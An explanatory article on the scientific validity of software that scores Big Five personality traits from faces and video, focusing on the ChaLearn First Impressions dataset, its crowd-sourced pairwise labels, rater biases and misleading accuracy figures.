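# Inferring Big Five Personality Traits from Faces and Video: Scientific Validity and Criticism

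## Personality traits, how they are measured, and how software scores a face

In automatic personality assessment from faces and video, software scores a person on several personality traits from a photograph or short recording. It is part of personality computing, a field that also estimates personality from text, speech, social media posts and phone records. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), a survey of the field, lists recruitment, marketing and health care among its applications. One active area of research is scoring job applicants from asynchronous video interviews, in which candidates record answers to set questions with no interviewer present. Critics see personality assessment from faces and video as a return of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the form of the face.

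Judging the technique takes some knowledge of what a trait score is, how psychologists obtain one, and what software does with it.

### The Big Five and how psychologists measure them

A personality trait is a habitual pattern of behavior, thought and emotion that stays fairly stable over time. Most software in this area scores the Big Five, a set of broad traits that psychologists derived largely from the adjectives people use to describe themselves and each other:

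- Openness covers curiosity and imagination. Someone high in openness might spend a free afternoon at an exhibition of art they know nothing about.
- Conscientiousness covers order and reliability. A highly conscientious person pays the electricity bill on the day it arrives.
- Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. An extravert starts conversations with strangers on a train.
- Agreeableness covers kindness and trust. When a friend turns up late, an agreeable person assumes there was a good reason.
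- Neuroticism covers anxiety and emotional instability. A person high in neuroticism lies awake over a mildly critical email.

Each trait is a scale on which most people score near the middle. Each also combines narrower tendencies, so a quiet person who readily takes charge and a talkative one who never does can get the same extraversion score. Some researchers reverse neuroticism and call it emotional stability, which flips the sign of every result for that trait. Researchers have long disputed whether the traits are anything more than convenient summaries of how people talk. *First Impressions* (Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2018), a survey of software that scores personality from images, reports the usual reply that the same five traits keep appearing across situations and cultures. However, some researchers have failed to find openness as a distinct trait in Chinese, Japanese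 and Philippine samples.

Psychologists usually measure the traits with a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, describe a widely used one with 60 short statements, twelve for each trait. "Worries a lot" counts toward neuroticism and "Keeps things neat and tidy" toward conscientiousness. Answers run from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"), as in the 30-statement short form reproduced in EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California, San Diego. Half the statements are scored in reverse, so a person who strongly agrees with "Tends to be quiet" gets a 1 for extraversion on that item. This balance cancels out some people's habit of agreeing with everything.

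The other established method is the observer report, in which people who know the person rate them on the same statements. Researchers often average several such reports, as in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*. Both methods have weaknesses. People may describe themselves too favorably, and a colleague knows little of how someone behaves at home.

An observer report here means a rating by a friend, partner or colleague. Ratings by strangers who have only watched a short clip do not count, even when the strangers use the same questionnaire. Psychologists describe these strangers as having zero acquaintance with the person. The traits that strangers attribute to a person are called that person's apparent personality.

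### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence on this subject consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. Researchers calculate it by converting each score to the number of standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) it lies above or below the group average, multiplying each person's two values together, and averaging the products.

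Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, illustrate the correlation coefficient, r, with the heights of fathers and sons, which correlated at 0.40 in data that Karl Pearson published in 1896. Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, here 16%. Estimating each son's height from his father's therefore gives squared errors that are on average 16% smaller than using the average height for every son, but the typical error is only about 8% smaller.

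A more intuitive reading comes from picking two father-and-son pairs at random and asking how often the taller father has the taller son. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, proposed explaining correlations this way. When both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.40 it comes to 63%, against 50% for a coin toss.

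The formula can be derived geometrically. Each point on a plot represents two randomly chosen father-son pairs, with the difference between the fathers on one axis and the difference between the sons on the other. With no correlation, the cloud of points is round, and half of it lies in the two quarters where both differences have the same sign. A positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal. Rescaling the plot to make the cloud round again widens each of those quarters from 90 degrees to 90 degrees plus the arcsine of r. For r = 0.40 the arcsine is 23.6 degrees, so the two wedges together cover 227 of the 360 degrees and contain 63% of the points.

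Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, also translates a correlation into the percentage of people who fall in the same third (low, middle or high) on both measures. Guessing would get 33.3%. The table shows all three interpretations for correlations that Mõttus takes from personality research.

| r | What it relates | Shared variance | Two random people in the right order | Same third on both (Mõttus) |
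|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Conscientiousness and physical health | 0.25% | 51.6% | 34.7% |
| 0.15 | A parent's trait and the child's | 2.25% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| 0.25 | Conscientiousness and job performance | 6.25% | 58.0% | 40.5% |
| 0.50 | Self-report and report by someone close | 25% | 66.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.70 | Two questionnaires for neuroticism | 49% | 74.7% | 58.4% |

The row for job performance matters most for hiring. At r = 0.25, an applicant in the top third for conscientiousness has a 43.6% chance of becoming a top-third performer, compared with 33.3% for an applicant picked at random. An employer filling hundreds of posts could benefit from that difference. But most highly conscientious applicants will still not be top performers, so the score is a poor basis for telling any one of them that they are likely to excel.

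### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated on the same person. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms, then 74, then 67 within a minute is too unreliable to be useful. Soto and John had 110 students complete their questionnaire twice, eight weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 across traits and averaged 0.80. Software that scores faces should likewise give nearly the same scores to two photographs of one person taken on the same day.

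Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the trait it is named after. A test can give consistent results and still lack it. If a school sets a mathematics exam in dense English for pupils who have just begun to learn the language, the same pupils will do badly every time, and their marks will mostly reflect how well they read English.

Psychologists use several kinds of evidence to assess construct validity, because no single statistic can establish it. Soto and John checked that their scales agreed with other established Big Five questionnaires and predicted relevant outcomes, such as friends finding agreeable people likable. They also asked people who knew 184 of the students, mostly friends and romantic partners, to describe them. On the same trait, self-reports and these reports correlated at 0.56 on average, from 0.42 for openness to 0.69 for extraversion. On mismatched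 traits, such as a student's own rating of extraversion and the other person's rating of the student's conscientiousness, the average was 0.11. The low correlation between mismatched traits is as important as the higher one, because a questionnaire that only measured how favorably people were viewed would produce sizable correlations for both.

An average of 0.56 is high for psychology. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* gives 0.30 to 0.55 as the usual range for agreement between people's descriptions of themselves and other people's descriptions of them. But even at 0.56, the two descriptions share less than a third of their variance. Neither is the trait itself, so it would be a mistake to treat the questionnaire as a perfect standard for judging other measures.

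### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Software could try to estimate three things from a fifteen-second clip of a woman smiling as she describes a holiday: how she feels at that moment, how extraverted strangers would judge her to be after watching the clip, and how extraverted she would rate herself on a questionnaire. If she is shy but fond of the holiday, she might be happy, look extraverted to strangers, and report low extraversion, and all three answers would be correct.

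Emotion recognition estimates what a person is feeling. Emotions are temporary states that depend on the situation, whereas traits describe what is typical of a person over years. Engineers often mix the two. PersEmoN, a system from 2019, predicts emotion and personality together from the same face images, and *EMMR* (2026) uses emotion as a step toward personality scores in recorded interviews. A link between emotion and personality is plausible, since anxious people presumably look anxious more often, but using it still means inferring a lasting trait from a few seconds of behavior.

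Vinciarelli and Mohammadi (2014) distinguished "recognition", which infers a person's true personality, from "perception", which infers the personality others attribute to that person. Jacques Junior and colleagues wrote behavior as a function of the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), and apparent personality as a function that also includes the observer, A = f(P, S, O). The correct answer for the same clip therefore depends on who the observers are. Developers evaluate a system that predicts apparent personality by how closely it matches the observers' ratings, without measuring the person's actual personality.

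Computer scientists have not kept to these terms. Many call questionnaire scores "true" or "real" personality, which overstates what a questionnaire can measure, and many call both tasks personality recognition, which hides the difference between them. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2022) say in *Deep Personality Trait Recognition* that their survey concerns actual, self-assessed traits. But of the eight datasets they compare, five use other people's impressions as Big Five scores, one uses ratings of emotion, and only two use scores from the participants themselves or people who know them.

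*Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* (2026) also points out that questionnaires and observer ratings differ in scope. A questionnaire asks about typical behavior across many situations, while observers of a recording rate behavior in one brief task. Some disagreement is therefore expected even if everyone involved is accurate.

### From a clip to five scores

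The software works in much the same way whatever its task. In *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models*, Liao, Song and Gunes (2022) rebuilt a range of published systems on a common pipeline and describe the usual steps.

The program begins by picking still frames from the video. For fifteen-second clips, Liao and colleagues cut each clip into 100 equal pieces and keep the first frame of each. A face detector then finds the face in every frame, crops it out, and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly the same place in every picture. The resulting image is 112 pixels on each side. Many systems also keep the full frame, including hair, clothes and the room behind. A photograph is processed the same way, as a single frame without sound.

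Next, the program turns everything into numbers. An image is already a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and a neural network condenses that grid into a much shorter list called features. For sound, one system that Liao and colleagues rebuilt splits a clip's audio into 3,059 short slices and describes each with 13 numbers that capture its tone. If the system also uses words, speech recognition software transcribes them and a language model converts the transcript into features. *Traits Run Deep* (2025) combines language-model features with visible and audible behavior.

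The program then combines, or fuses, these sources. It can score the picture and the sound separately and average the results. Or it can join the lists of features end to end, for instance 256 numbers for the image and 256 for the sound, and pass all 512 to a final network layer with five outputs, one per trait.

Those outputs are meaningless before training. Each clip in the training set is labeled with the five scores the software should reproduce, and training gradually adjusts the network's internal settings to shrink the gap between its outputs and those labels. Many systems apply a clip's labels to every frame. Liao and colleagues point out that this can give the network nearly identical pictures with conflicting scores, because two people with different personalities can look much alike for a fraction of a second.

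The last step is to test the network on clips not used in training. Developers usually set aside one portion of the data to decide when to stop training and another for the final result. The people in the test clips should also be new. ChaLearn First Impressions, the most widely used collection, has 10,000 clips but only 2,764 people, so many appear more than once. If the same person appears in both training and testing, the network can do well by recognizing a face, voice or bedroom and repeating the score it learned for it.

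The software gets information about personality only from the labels it is trained on. If the same network were trained on the same clips with questionnaire answers instead of strangers' ratings, its "conscientiousness" score would mean something different. If the strangers tended to think that people in glasses were well organized, software that accurately predicts their ratings will give people in glasses high scores. Jacques Junior and colleagues warn that raters' unconscious preconceptions enter trained systems in this way.

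Questionnaire labels also depend on human judgment. In a study of facial photographs, Kachur and colleagues trained a network on self-reported traits and wrote that this avoided the unreliability of human raters. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* objects that human raters labeled those data too, since the participants rated themselves.

People who develop or sell these systems make three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that software can predict the impressions strangers form of a person. Testing this means comparing its scores with strangers' ratings of people who were not in the training data. The second, stronger claim is that software can predict real traits, which requires its scores to match questionnaire answers from the people being scored or from those who know them well. The third and strongest is that the match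 comes from the face itself, and that something in its form carries information about character. A correlation alone cannot establish this, because age, lighting, grooming, a practiced smile or an expensive camera could also link a picture to a score.

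## Apparent personality: what the ChaLearn First Impressions labels record

The First Impressions dataset comes from ChaLearn, an organization that runs machine-learning competitions. Its labels record apparent personality, so their meaning depends on who watched the clips and what the organizers asked them.

### Where the clips come from

To build the collection for a competition, Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016, *ChaLearn LAP 2016*) downloaded 13,951 YouTube videos, favoring question-and-answer videos, in which one person usually talks to the camera with clear sound and little movement in the background. After they removed videos that were too short or not in English, 8,581 remained. A program then cut 32,139 fifteen-second clips from these, keeping only stretches where it found exactly one face, with at least one visible eye, in three quarters of the frames. Finally, the team manually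 removed clips with blurred speakers, advertisements, abrupt cuts or young children. This left 10,000 clips from 3,060 videos on 2,764 channels.

The speakers are people who film themselves for an audience, not job applicants. The most common tags on their videos include "Q&A", "vlog", "makeup", "beauty" and "funny".

The team considered giving people personality questionnaires but decided against it because they thought the results would be biased and variable, and because conducting their own interviews would not have produced data on this scale. They acknowledged that viewers' perceptions are not the same as real traits, but considered them equally useful for situations such as job interviews and dating. That is reasonable if the aim is to anticipate how an interviewer will react to a candidate, but perceptions are much less useful to an employer who wants to know how the candidate will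 behave six months into the job.

### One adjective pair for each trait

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their instructions were to imagine being human resources specialists at a rapidly growing company, screening candidates who had already passed a competence check. Each worker saw two clips side by side and compared the speakers on five adjective pairs, answering "left", "right" or "don't know". A sixth question was which speaker the worker would rather invite to a job interview.

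| Trait | Choice offered to workers | What a questionnaire covers |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Friendly or reserved | Sociability, assertiveness, energy |
| Agreeableness | Authentic or self-interested | Kindness, trust |
| Conscientiousness | Organized or sloppy | Order, reliability |
| Neuroticism | Comfortable or uneasy | Anxiety, emotional instability |
| Openness | Imaginative or practical | Curiosity, imagination |

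Soto and John's questionnaire has twelve statements for each trait. The ChaLearn labels use one adjective pair in place of all twelve, and some of the pairs fit badly. A sales manager who dominates every meeting would score high on extraversion in a questionnaire, but viewers might well find a quieter colleague friendlier, and friendliness is arguably closer to agreeableness. "Comfortable" has a similar problem, since someone who has posted many videos may look at ease on camera and still worry a lot. "Organized" is the closest match, although a viewer can't tell from fifteen seconds of video whether a person pays bills on time.

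The openness question, "Imaginative or practical", makes workers choose between two good qualities that many people combine, and workers apparently found it the hardest. Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) released the original choices for around 345,000 pairs of clips in *Person Perception Biases Exposed*. After they removed the "don't know" answers, 321,684 pairs remained for extraversion and 307,513 for openness, so workers declined to choose in roughly 7% and 11% of cases, respectively.

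The dataset relies on narrow questions but has many judgments. Each clip appears in about 64 comparisons (321,684 pairs across 10,000 clips), which gives a much steadier result than one viewer's opinion. Adding viewers doesn't broaden the questions, so 64 answers about who looks friendlier give a good measure of apparent friendliness but little information about apparent assertiveness.

The neuroticism label is reversed. Workers picked the speaker who seemed more comfortable, so a high score means someone looked calm, and ChaLearn's *Data description* lists the trait as emotional stability.

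### Turning choices into scores

Asking people to choose between two clips avoids the problem that some people rate more harshly than others. If one worker gives nearly everyone a 6 out of 10 and another gives nearly everyone an 8, a clip's score depends partly on which worker saw it. These differences between workers are hard to measure and correct when thousands of them each judge a small share of the clips. But a harsh judge and a lenient judge can still agree on which of two people looks more organized. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) argue for the method more generally in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, comparing it with the common practice of majority voting.

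Software needs a number for each clip, however, and choices between pairs do not supply one directly. Ponce-López and colleagues obtained the numbers with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) credits the idea to Zermelo in 1929 and its later formal treatment to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The model gives every clip a hidden score, s, and assumes that the chance of a viewer choosing clip j over clip i depends only on the difference between their scores:

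P(j over i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_j − s_i))

Equal scores give each clip a 50% chance. A lead of 0.69 gives the higher clip a 67% chance, and a lead of 1.39 gives it 80%.

Suppose nine workers compare Ana with Ben, and six find Ana friendlier. The odds in Ana's favor are two to one, so the model scores her higher than Ben by the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. Another nine compare Ben with Chloe, and six choose Ben, so he scores 0.69 higher than Chloe. Only differences matter, so we can set Chloe's score to 0, which puts Ben at 0.69 and Ana at 1.39. Nobody has compared Ana with Chloe, but the model predicts that 80% of viewers would choose Ana, because multiplying the two-to-one odds gives four to one.

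Now suppose ten workers do compare Ana with Chloe, and only five choose Ana. No set of scores can reproduce all three results. Ponce-López and colleagues used the usual solution, maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the whole set of choices most probable. Here it would shrink both gaps to 0.21. Ana would then have a 55% chance of beating Ben and a 60% chance of beating Chloe, and the scores would match none of the three results exactly.

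The last step rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. In either version of the example, Chloe gets 0, Ben 0.5 and Ana 1. Each label therefore shows a clip's position relative to the other clips. A conscientiousness label of 0.8 does not mean that someone is 80% organized, or that they would look organized compared with a different group of people.

The project was affordable because clips could be linked without being compared directly. Ten thousand clips can form almost 50 million pairs, and the workers judged fewer than 1% of them. A companion paper, *Overcoming Calibration Problems in Pattern Labeling with Pairwise Ratings*, used simulations to work out how many pairs were needed for a given accuracy. The creators also chose the pairs so that a short chain of comparisons connects any two clips.

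The model assumes one true order of the clips for each trait and treats every departure from that order as random error. If older viewers consistently find a speaker sloppy and younger viewers find the same speaker organized, the model places the speaker somewhere in between, which matches neither group's view. In their survey of the field, Jacques Junior and colleagues criticize averaging over observers in this way.

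### How far viewers agreed

Only one worker judged each pair of clips, so the collection can't be used to check whether two viewers would have made the same choice. To test this, Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018) ran a separate experiment, reported in *Explaining First Impressions*. Six men and six women, with an average age of 27, all judged the same 100 pairs, drawn at random from the collection.

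The researchers measured agreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the raters make the same choice and 1 when they split evenly. Average entropy ranged from 0.72 for conscientiousness to 0.85 for openness. If raters had only two possible answers, these values would correspond to about 80% and 72% of them, respectively, choosing the same person. The conversion is approximate because raters could also answer "don't know".

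Those percentages overstate agreement, because a small group can split unevenly by chance. Twelve people tossing coins would average an entropy of about 0.94. Escalante and colleagues found that raters were more consistent than chance on every trait, but their openness ratings were much closer to chance than to full agreement. A dozen young adults in a controlled setting may also agree more than thousands of online workers.

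For the main collection, Escalante and colleagues report that the fitted scores reconstructed the workers' pairwise judgments with a test accuracy above 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The scores clearly capture something that viewers share, but they get about a third of individual choices wrong, so software that reproduced the labels perfectly would still often disagree with a new viewer.

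### Five traits or one good impression?

The sixth question, about the interview, was almost redundant. Escalante and colleagues describe a regression that predicted the interview label from the five trait labels and explained about 91% of its variance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.95.

One explanation is that workers followed the instructions, judging five separate traits and then weighing them up. Another is that workers formed a single favorable or unfavorable impression of each speaker and let it guide all six answers, which psychologists call the halo effect. The task's design made this more likely, because the same worker answered all six questions about the same two people in one sitting, and four of the five adjective pairs have an obviously better end.

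The 91% figure does not distinguish between the two explanations, because the traits would predict the interview label just as well if workers had judged five unrelated traits and then added them up to choose a candidate. A better test is whether the trait labels correlate with each other. Ponce-López and colleagues found some correlation, mainly among extraversion, emotional stability and openness. A pure halo effect would have produced strong correlations among all five.

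The traits also had very different weights in the regression. Conscientiousness contributed most to the interview label (a coefficient above 0.33) and extraversion least (below 0.09). If every trait rating had reflected one overall impression equally well, the five weights should have been about the same. It makes sense that people acting as recruiters cared more about who looked organized than about who looked friendly.

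Labels for different groups of speakers suggest that both explanations are partly true. Women's advantage over men was largest for extraversion and openness and disappeared for agreeableness, whereas a general preference for women would have raised their ratings on all five traits. African-American speakers were rated lower than white speakers on every trait by similar amounts, as one would expect if viewers thought less well of them overall. The labels seem to mix a general impression with more specific ones, and developers who use them cannot easily separate the two.

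### Gender, ethnicity, age and looks

These group differences come mainly from the 2020 paper that released the raw choices. For each kind of pair, Jacques Junior and colleagues compared how often workers chose the member of one group with how often that group's member ended up with the higher final score. Because final scores can tie, the two groups' percentages for higher scores do not quite add up to 100%. In the table, "stable" means emotionally stable.

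| Trait | Workers chose the woman over the man | Woman has the higher score | Workers chose the white over the African-American speaker | White speaker has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 55.3% | 61.6% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Open | 53.6% | 59.6% | 53.6% | 59.1% |
| Conscientious | 52.1% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 56.6% |
| Stable | 51.4% | 52.7% | 52.2% | 55.5% |
| Agreeable | 49.7% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 56.6% |
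| Invited to interview | 51.8% | 53.6% | 53.0% | 56.8% |

The gender and ethnicity labels also reflect perceptions, since crowd workers supplied them. The speakers are 55% women and 45% men, and 86% white, 11% African-American and 3% Asian, so comparisons involving Asian speakers rest on far fewer pairs. Workers chose about evenly between Asian and white speakers on most traits, but they favored Asian speakers over African-American speakers on all five.

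To study age and attractiveness, the researchers compared only white speakers of the same gender and used software to estimate both attributes. The attractiveness software was trained on 5,500 photographs rated for beauty by 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27, so its scores reflect the taste of that age group. The wider the gap in estimated attractiveness, the more often workers chose the better-looking speaker. This tendency was stronger for some traits than others, and stronger between women than between men. Workers also tended to prefer the older of two men, except on extraversion and openness, and the younger of two women on nearly every measure. However, few pairs had very large gaps in age or attractiveness, so the results for those pairs are less certain.

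Escalante and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the interview labels after sorting speakers into age groups by hand. Women were most likely to get an above-average label between 19 and 24, while men's chances rose steadily through working age. Overall, 56.0% of women and 49.5% of men had above-average interview labels, as did 53.9% of white speakers and 44.4% of African-American speakers.

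Both papers call these differences bias, but the labels alone cannot prove that. The women in these videos may really have behaved in a friendlier way than the men. Someone giving a cheerful makeup tutorial and someone reviewing a video game may differ in manner for reasons unrelated to a viewer's prejudice. Nobody measured the speakers' behavior or personality independently, so the impressions cannot be checked. It is harder to believe that real differences in behavior explain why African-American speakers were rated lower on all five traits and on the interview invitation. It is also hard to believe that organization really increases with age among men but declines among women.

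### Does the conversion add bias?

Gaps are nearly always wider in the final scores than in the raw choices. For extraversion, raters chose the woman in 55.3% of mixed pairs, but the woman had the higher final score in 61.6%. Jacques Junior and colleagues conclude that converting choices into scores may magnify biases, and urge researchers to revise the conversion carefully.

The two percentages measure different things, though, and the second should be larger even if the conversion is perfect, because combining many noisy choices reveals small, consistent differences. If every woman in the collection looked very slightly friendlier than every man, viewers comparing a woman with a man would still often choose the man, and women might win only 55% of the choices. A perfect set of scores would nevertheless rank the woman higher in 100% of those pairs.

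A rough calculation shows how much of the widening this accounts for. Call w the share of mixed pairs in which the woman has the higher score, and q the share of choices that agree with the order of the scores. If disagreements fall at random, the share of choices that women win should be

½ + (2q − 1)(w − ½)

For extraversion, w is 62.7% when ties are excluded, and the formula gives the observed 55.3% if q is about 71%. For the other rows of the table, in both the gender and ethnicity columns, q must be between 65% and 71%, except for agreeableness by gender, where both figures are too close to 50% for the calculation to be meaningful. This range agrees well with the test accuracy of more than 0.65 that Escalante and colleagues report for the scores. Ordinary noise in the workers' choices is therefore enough to explain most of the widening.

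In 554 comparisons between an Asian woman and an African-American man, workers said the woman looked more organized 49.5% of the time. But the woman has the higher final score in 60.1% of those pairs, and the man in 37.9%. Each score draws on all of a clip's comparisons, including those against other people, so the person workers chose in a direct comparison can still end up with the lower score. With so few pairs, part of the discrepancy may be chance.

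Even where the conversion only removes noise, developers have little reason to be reassured, because software trained on the scores learns the wider gap. If viewers' shared impressions include a prejudice, measuring those impressions more precisely also measures the prejudice more precisely.

### One speaker, two labels

Escalante and colleagues show frames from different videos in which the same YouTube user appears. The speaker's conscientiousness label is 0.58 in one video and 0.78 in another, and the interview label is 0.58 in the first and 0.74 in the second. The other four traits hardly differ, with extraversion at 0.66 and 0.62, for example. The 0.20 gap in conscientiousness is large for this collection, where a typical clip lies about 0.13 from the average. It is also larger than usual for one person, since the standard deviation between videos of the same user was 0.055 on this trait.

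Two very different conscientiousness labels for the same speaker could both be right, because they record how the speaker came across in each video. The speaker may have looked tidier in the second video, or talked about something that made them sound more methodical. If the labels measured the speaker's actual conscientiousness, at least one would have to be badly wrong, since a trait does not change that much between uploads. Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* that the same person can have different correct labels in different clips because the organizers labeled each clip separately. In their survey, Jacques Junior and colleagues cite research by Todorov and Porter in which first impressions also varied between photographs of the same face.

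Chance is a third possible explanation, and it probably accounts for some of the gap between the speaker's labels. Different workers judged the two videos, comparing them with different clips. An average clip in 64 comparisons should win about 32, but it could easily win anywhere from 24 to 40 by chance.

Because the face is the same in both videos, a network trained on them must either use whatever else changed, such as the expression, clothes, lighting or room, to reproduce both labels, or treat the difference as noise. Smiling is one likely cue. In the same survey, Jacques Junior and colleagues show that averaging the faces of the 100 people with the highest extraversion labels produces a smiling face.

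### What the creators wanted the labels for

The collection began as part of a hiring project. Ponce-López and colleagues describe a larger effort on "speed interviews" and plans to add handwritten letters and traditional CVs to the videos. ChaLearn's announcement of the competition's second round, *2016 Looking at People ICPR Challenge* (2016), presents the Big Five as traits that hiring managers know well. In a 2017 competition, the organizers asked teams to predict the interview label and explain each recommendation in words a recruiter could understand.

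By 2018 the stated aim was to expose human bias. Escalante and colleagues wrote that nobody should use this research to build systems that "dislike a person's face and deny them a job interview". They wanted software that looks at the face and explains why a biased human turned the person down. The journal version, *Modeling, Recognizing, and Explaining Apparent Personality From Videos* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues), adds that employers should not base hiring decisions on apparent personality and that the tools are not for screening applicants before an interview. But it also says that recruitment can benefit from automated job screening in some initial stages, which is difficult to reconcile with those warnings.

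In their 2020 re-analysis, Jacques Junior and colleagues say more directly that the technology is not ready for legal applications or for anything that determines people's opportunities, such as job interviews. They also worry about privacy and mass manipulation. They see better uses in social robots, which might approach people more naturally if they could anticipate how people come across to one another.

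The collection is only partly suited to exposing bias. The judges were online workers playing the part of recruiters, so their choices are weak evidence about what real recruiters do. Tracing a bias to its source would also require information about the judges, such as whether men and women favored different speakers. Jacques Junior and colleagues recognize this, but say that matching the judges' attributes to the speakers' would need a separate discussion of privacy and ethics. For future collections, Escalante and colleagues recommend several annotators from diverse backgrounds for each video, and a better balance of ethnicity and gender among the speakers. So far, simply counting whom the workers chose, without any software that scores faces, has revealed the most about their preferences.

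## What "91% accuracy" on First Impressions means

Papers about software trained on First Impressions usually report an "accuracy" of about 91%. This is one minus the average error on a 0-to-1 trait scale, not the share of people the software gets right. A program that ignores the video and gives everyone the average score gets about 88%.

### How the score works

The label and the software's prediction are both numbers between 0 and 1. The score for a trait is one minus the average gap between them:

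accuracy = 1 − average of |label − prediction|

Suppose three clips have extraversion labels of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. A program that predicts 0.55 for everyone has errors of 0.15, 0 and 0.15, which average 0.10, so it scores 90%. A program that predicts 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 puts the three people in the wrong order, but its errors are 0.20, 0 and 0.20, so it still scores 87%. Most labels in First Impressions lie near the middle of the scale, so a guess near the middle is usually close.

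Giving everyone the average score is known as the mean baseline, and a useful model has to beat it.

The competition papers make this harder to see, because they print a different formula. Both Ponce-López and colleagues, writing about the 2016 competition, and Escalante and colleagues, writing about the 2017 one, divide the software's error by the error of the mean baseline:

accuracy = 1 − (software's average error ÷ mean baseline's average error)

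By this formula, the mean baseline would score exactly 0. It scores 0.88 in the 2017 results, so the organizers cannot have used the formula they printed. Ponce-López and colleagues explain in a footnote that the competition leaderboard left out the division, which does not change the ranking. Later papers also leave it out. For example, *Multi-modal Expressive Personality Recognition in Data Non-ideal Audiovisual* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), on a system that uses the face and voice, defines the score as one minus the average gap.

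The 2016 paper also has a table of "normalized" scores, in which the winning team averages 0.40, but these don't follow the printed formula either. The last-placed team's predictions explained only 0.4% of the variance in the labels, yet its normalized score is 0.19, and random guessing gets 0.09. Under the printed formula, both should be close to 0 or negative. Calculating the improvement over the mean baseline directly from the plain scores is safer.

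### The 2017 results against the mean baseline

Seventy-two participants registered in 2017 to predict the five traits and the interview label, and four teams made valid final submissions. Escalante and colleagues report scores for the winning team, BU-NKU, and for the mean baseline. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those scores.

| Label | Mean baseline | Winner | Average error, baseline to winner | Error removed |
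|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.8745 | 0.9197 | 0.126 to 0.080 | 36% |
| Extraversion | 0.8780 | 0.9212 | 0.122 to 0.079 | 35% |
| Emotional stability | 0.8773 | 0.9146 | 0.123 to 0.085 | 30% |
| Openness | 0.8833 | 0.9170 | 0.117 to 0.083 | 29% |
| Agreeableness | 0.8935 | 0.9137 | 0.107 to 0.086 | 19% |
| Invited to interview | 0.8817 | 0.9209 | 0.118 to 0.079 | 33% |

Across the five traits, the best system cut the error by about 30% compared with a baseline that predicts the mean score for every clip. That is a real improvement, but "92% accuracy" gives a poor idea of its size. The winner scored almost the same on agreeableness and emotional stability, but the baseline scores higher on agreeableness, so the system cut the error there by only 19%, against 30% for emotional stability. The 2016 teams also found agreeableness the hardest trait to predict. The workers had judged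 it by whether a speaker seemed authentic or self-interested, which may be difficult to see in fifteen seconds.

The fourth-placed team, FDMB, scored 0.8721 on the interview label, below the mean baseline's 0.8817. It also scored below the baseline on four of the five traits and beat it by less than 0.001 on the fifth, extraversion. Its scores of 86% to 89% would look respectable without the baseline for comparison.

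Escalante and colleagues call this result "somewhat concerning" and attribute it to the labels having nearly the same distribution in the training and test clips. They call the average a safe guess that fails for people with unusually high or low labels, and suggest adding measures that reward accurate predictions for those people.

### Two measures that are easier to interpret

Correlations are more informative because software gets no credit for giving everyone the same score. Ponce-López and colleagues report that the 2016 winner's predictions explained 45% of the variance in the labels on average, from 34% for agreeableness to 54% for conscientiousness. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.67, 0.58 and 0.74. With a correlation of 0.67, the software puts two randomly chosen clips in the same order as the labels about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

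Escalante and colleagues also split each label into high or low at the training average. The 2017 winning team's system classified 75.6% of clips correctly, averaged over the five traits, and 77.1% for the interview label. So software with "92% accuracy" gets about one in four clips wrong when choosing between high and low. Many of those mistakes presumably involve people near the dividing line, where the difference matters least.

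Another weakness in the 2016 results is that the predictions were pulled toward the average, as Ponce-López and colleagues found when they plotted them against the labels. Training a network to keep its average error small discourages extreme scores, since a wrong one adds a large error. But a recruiter who wants to shortlist the top 5% of applicants is interested in those extreme scores.

The other weakness is that the software distinguished less between the traits than the viewers did. The correlation between any two traits was 25% to 35% higher in the teams' predictions than in the labels. Part of the increase may come from the software smoothing out random noise in the labels. Even so, an employer would learn less from five predicted scores than from five separate judgments.

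### What the face, scene, sound and words each add

The organizers built their own system for comparison, and it beat three of the four teams. One neural network processed single frames, including the background, and another processed the audio. For the words, they tried counting the 5,000 most frequent terms in each transcript and using a language model trained on books. The next table averages their results over the five traits and shows the improvement over the mean baseline, which averages 0.881.

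| What the software received | Score | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Words, counted | 0.884 | 3% |
| Words, through a language model | 0.887 | 5% |
| Sound | 0.900 | 16% |
| Picture | 0.904 | 19% |
| Picture and sound | 0.911 | 25% |
| Picture, sound and words | 0.912 | 26% |

People's words were almost useless for predicting the impressions they made, at least with the language models of 2017. Images and audio each worked much better, but the information in them overlaps, since combining them helped less than it should have if they carried entirely separate information.

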